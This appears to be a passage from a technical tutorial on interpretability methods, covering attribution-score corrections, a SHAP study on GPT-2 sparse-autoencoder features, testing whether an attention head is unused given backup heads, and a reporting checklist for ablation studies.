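Huang and Chan's correction, from January 2026, raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. For example, two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the scores become 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6 and stay in the same order. After this correction, every method keeps the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

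After the correction, random numbers had the lowest average sufficiency on both main models, Llama and Mistral, and no method clearly led. Grad-ELLM had the highest average necessity on both, but its average on one was only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random numbers. The methods tended to beat random numbers only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

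The correction equalises the amount of text but not how natural it is, since the model still receives blanks in the middle of sentences. It also leaves differences in how methods spread their scores, so two methods with the same ranking can get different results.

### Predicting an intervention before running it

Predicting a new result is harder than explaining an existing one, which a researcher can always find a way to do. The condition that Madsen and colleagues call agreement requires such a prediction. The researcher computes a predicted change in the logit, $\hat\Delta$, from the attribution scores alone, and only then runs the intervention and records the actual change, $\Delta$. The attribution passes if $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a stated tolerance.

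Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied a looser version of this idea to sparse-autoencoder features, asking only whether the scores put the features in the right order. They worked with layer 7 of GPT-2 small and sentences from film reviews, in these steps:

1. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the features and predicts whether a review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
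2. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the probe's answer, using Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input.
3. Steer GPT-2 by adding a set amount to one feature while the model runs, and record the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
4. Correlate the scores with the measured changes across 116 features, first by size and then with the sign included.

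| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Network probe, Shapley values | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The Shapley values weakly indicated which features mattered, but not the direction of their effect on the output. In repeated trials with 20 features each, no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

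The failure on direction may have a simple cause. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula, and the average score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\big(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j\big)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean over the 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its mean over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the two means should be nearly equal, and the sign of their difference is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.53. Its score is −0.06, although increasing the feature raises the probe's output. The raw weights avoid this problem, and they did predict direction. The result therefore says more against averaging signed Shapley values than against Shapley values for single sentences.

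Scores for single sentences predicted the direction of ablation effects better than averaged scores did, but still only weakly. Among the features active in a sentence, the single-sentence scores had an average correlation with the signed effects of ablation of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network probe. The averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44, and these negative values account for most of the gap.

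Another reason to expect a weak match is that the scores explain the probe's output, while the effects come from GPT-2. A probe can rely on information that GPT-2 never uses when predicting "wonderful" or "awful".

On the network probe, the three attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects. Methods built on similar assumptions can share an error, so agreement between them does not confirm an attribution. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Before treating a low correlation as a conflict, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that the methods score the same output, use the same baseline and have small approximation errors.

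Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change. When they added an opinion clause to a neutral sentence, Shapley values picked out the features that had changed with a ROC-AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one opinion word from a sentence, the ROC-AUC was 0.52, close to chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion shifts many features by small amounts, and they warn against taking an ablation with no effect as proof that no feature carries the information.

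### Testing the claim that a head was not used

Suppose a researcher ablates one late attention head during the name task, sees almost no change, and wants to claim that the model did not use the head. The claim has to refer to particular prompts and a particular output. Here the output is the margin between the logits of the two names, which is 3.0 in the intact model. With hypothetical numbers, the tests might go as follows:

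1. Vary the replacement. With zeros, the head's average output and its outputs on other prompts, the margin falls by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The researcher also looks at each prompt separately, in case large effects cancel in the average.
2. Compare the direct and total effects. The direct effect is 0.02, so later components are not hiding a large direct contribution.
3. Remove suspected backups. Two heads in earlier layers copy the same name. Ablating them lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.9, and ablating the late head as well lowers it to 1.7. The late head therefore contributes 1.2 once the other two are gone. Ablating other heads that do similar damage serves as a control.
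4. Freeze downstream components. The researcher ablates the two earlier heads again but holds the late head at its output from the intact run. The margin is now 1.8 instead of 2.9, so 1.1 of the 1.2 came from the late head changing its output in response.
5. Test sufficiency. The researcher replaces the outputs of all the name-copying heads with outputs from unrelated prompts, then restores only the late head's intact output. The margin rises by just 0.1.
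6. Predict new cases. For prompts with different names, the researcher writes down that ablating the late head alone will lower the margin by less than 0.05, and that ablating it after the two earlier heads will lower it by 1.0 to 1.4. Then they run both tests.

If the predictions hold, the late head is a backup component. The claim is roughly true of the intact model on prompts like these, but an engineer can safely delete the head only if the two earlier heads stay in place.

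Other patterns of results lead to other readings, and several don't settle the claim:

| Result | What it suggests | Verdict on "not used" |
|---|---|---|
| Only zero ablation has an effect | The head adds a constant amount, or zeros put the model in an abnormal state | Ambiguous |
| Large effects on single prompts average to 0 | The head matters, in opposite ways | False for those prompts |
| Large direct effect, total effect near 0 | A later component takes over after the ablation, or cancels the head in the intact model | Ambiguous until someone measures the later component in the intact model |
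| Both effects near 0, even with suspected backups removed | The head is unused, or it has other backups | Ambiguous |
| Effect appears once backups are removed, and the output falls if the head stays at its intact value | The head switches on after the damage | Supported for the intact model |
| Effect appears once backups are removed, and the output holds if the head stays at its intact value | The head was already sending a usable signal | Ambiguous |
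| The head alone is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing | The head can produce the output | Ambiguous |
| Predictions fail on new prompts | The explanation fits only the first set of prompts | Open again |

The sixth row stays ambiguous because a model can send a signal and then block it. When $q$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, the formula that Gong and colleagues used for a backup, $q + (1 - q)b$, gives the same output as $\min(1, q + b)$ in all four cases. In the backup formula $q$ blocks $b$, while in $\min(1, q + b)$ a later component adds both signals and caps the total. No experiment that only switches $q$ and $b$ on and off can distinguish these mechanisms, so the researcher has to measure what happens inside the later component.

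### How much a null result covers

A set of $n$ parts has $2^n$ subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the backups for any one head could be any of the $2^{143}$ subsets of the others, or about $10^{43}$. Removing the head together with each other head takes 143 experiments, and removing it with each pair takes 10,153. If any one of four heads is enough to produce the output, none of these experiments will show an effect, because each removes at most three heads and leaves at least one of the four.

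Random sampling gives a limited guarantee. If 300 randomly chosen pairs of heads show no joint effect, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all pairs have one, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, so around a hundred could still have an effect, and the sample doesn't test larger groups. Knowing the mechanism narrows the search far more. Wang and colleagues looked for backups among heads that write names to the output, which left only a few candidates.

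### What a study should disclose

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores have no meaning apart from the assumptions behind them, and in July 2026 they proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and it covers scores for input features, not for components inside a model. Most items have a natural counterpart for ablation, listed in the right-hand column.

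| Item on the checklist | Counterpart for an ablation study |
|---|---|
| The model and the exact output scored | The same, including which token and whether the output is a logit, a margin or a probability |
| What counts as one feature, and any smoothing or clipping of the map | Neurons, heads or layers, and at which token positions |
| The baseline | Zeros, an average or other prompts, and which prompts |
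| How the method fills in absent features | Whether later components could react |
| The path or the sampling of subsets | Which components the researchers removed together |
| The axioms that the method satisfies | Whether the effects of single removals add up |
| Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds | Number of prompts and replacements, and the spread across them |
| A sanity check | The effect of ablating similar components at random |
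| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Predictions on new prompts, including those that failed |
| Known failure modes that may apply | Suspected backups that nobody has tested |

In one worked example, a complete report on an image classifier takes one paragraph. It gives the network, the logit, the blurred baseline, the 200 integration steps and an error below 1%, then lists the test results and remaining risks.

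The original checklist does not require a test for redundancy. A study could compute occlusion scores, run a sanity check, report the result of a deletion test and satisfy every item without checking whether two low-scoring parts can compensate for each other's removal. A deletion test removes parts together, but it starts with the highest-scoring ones, so it reaches such a pair late, if at all, and its overall result does not identify the pair. The accompanying list of failure modes includes correlated features in the data but not redundant components.

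For the late head in the example, a careful report would list the three replacements, the number of prompts and the largest effect on any one prompt. It would also name the two earlier heads, report the fall of 1.2 after removing them, and state that no other combinations were tested.
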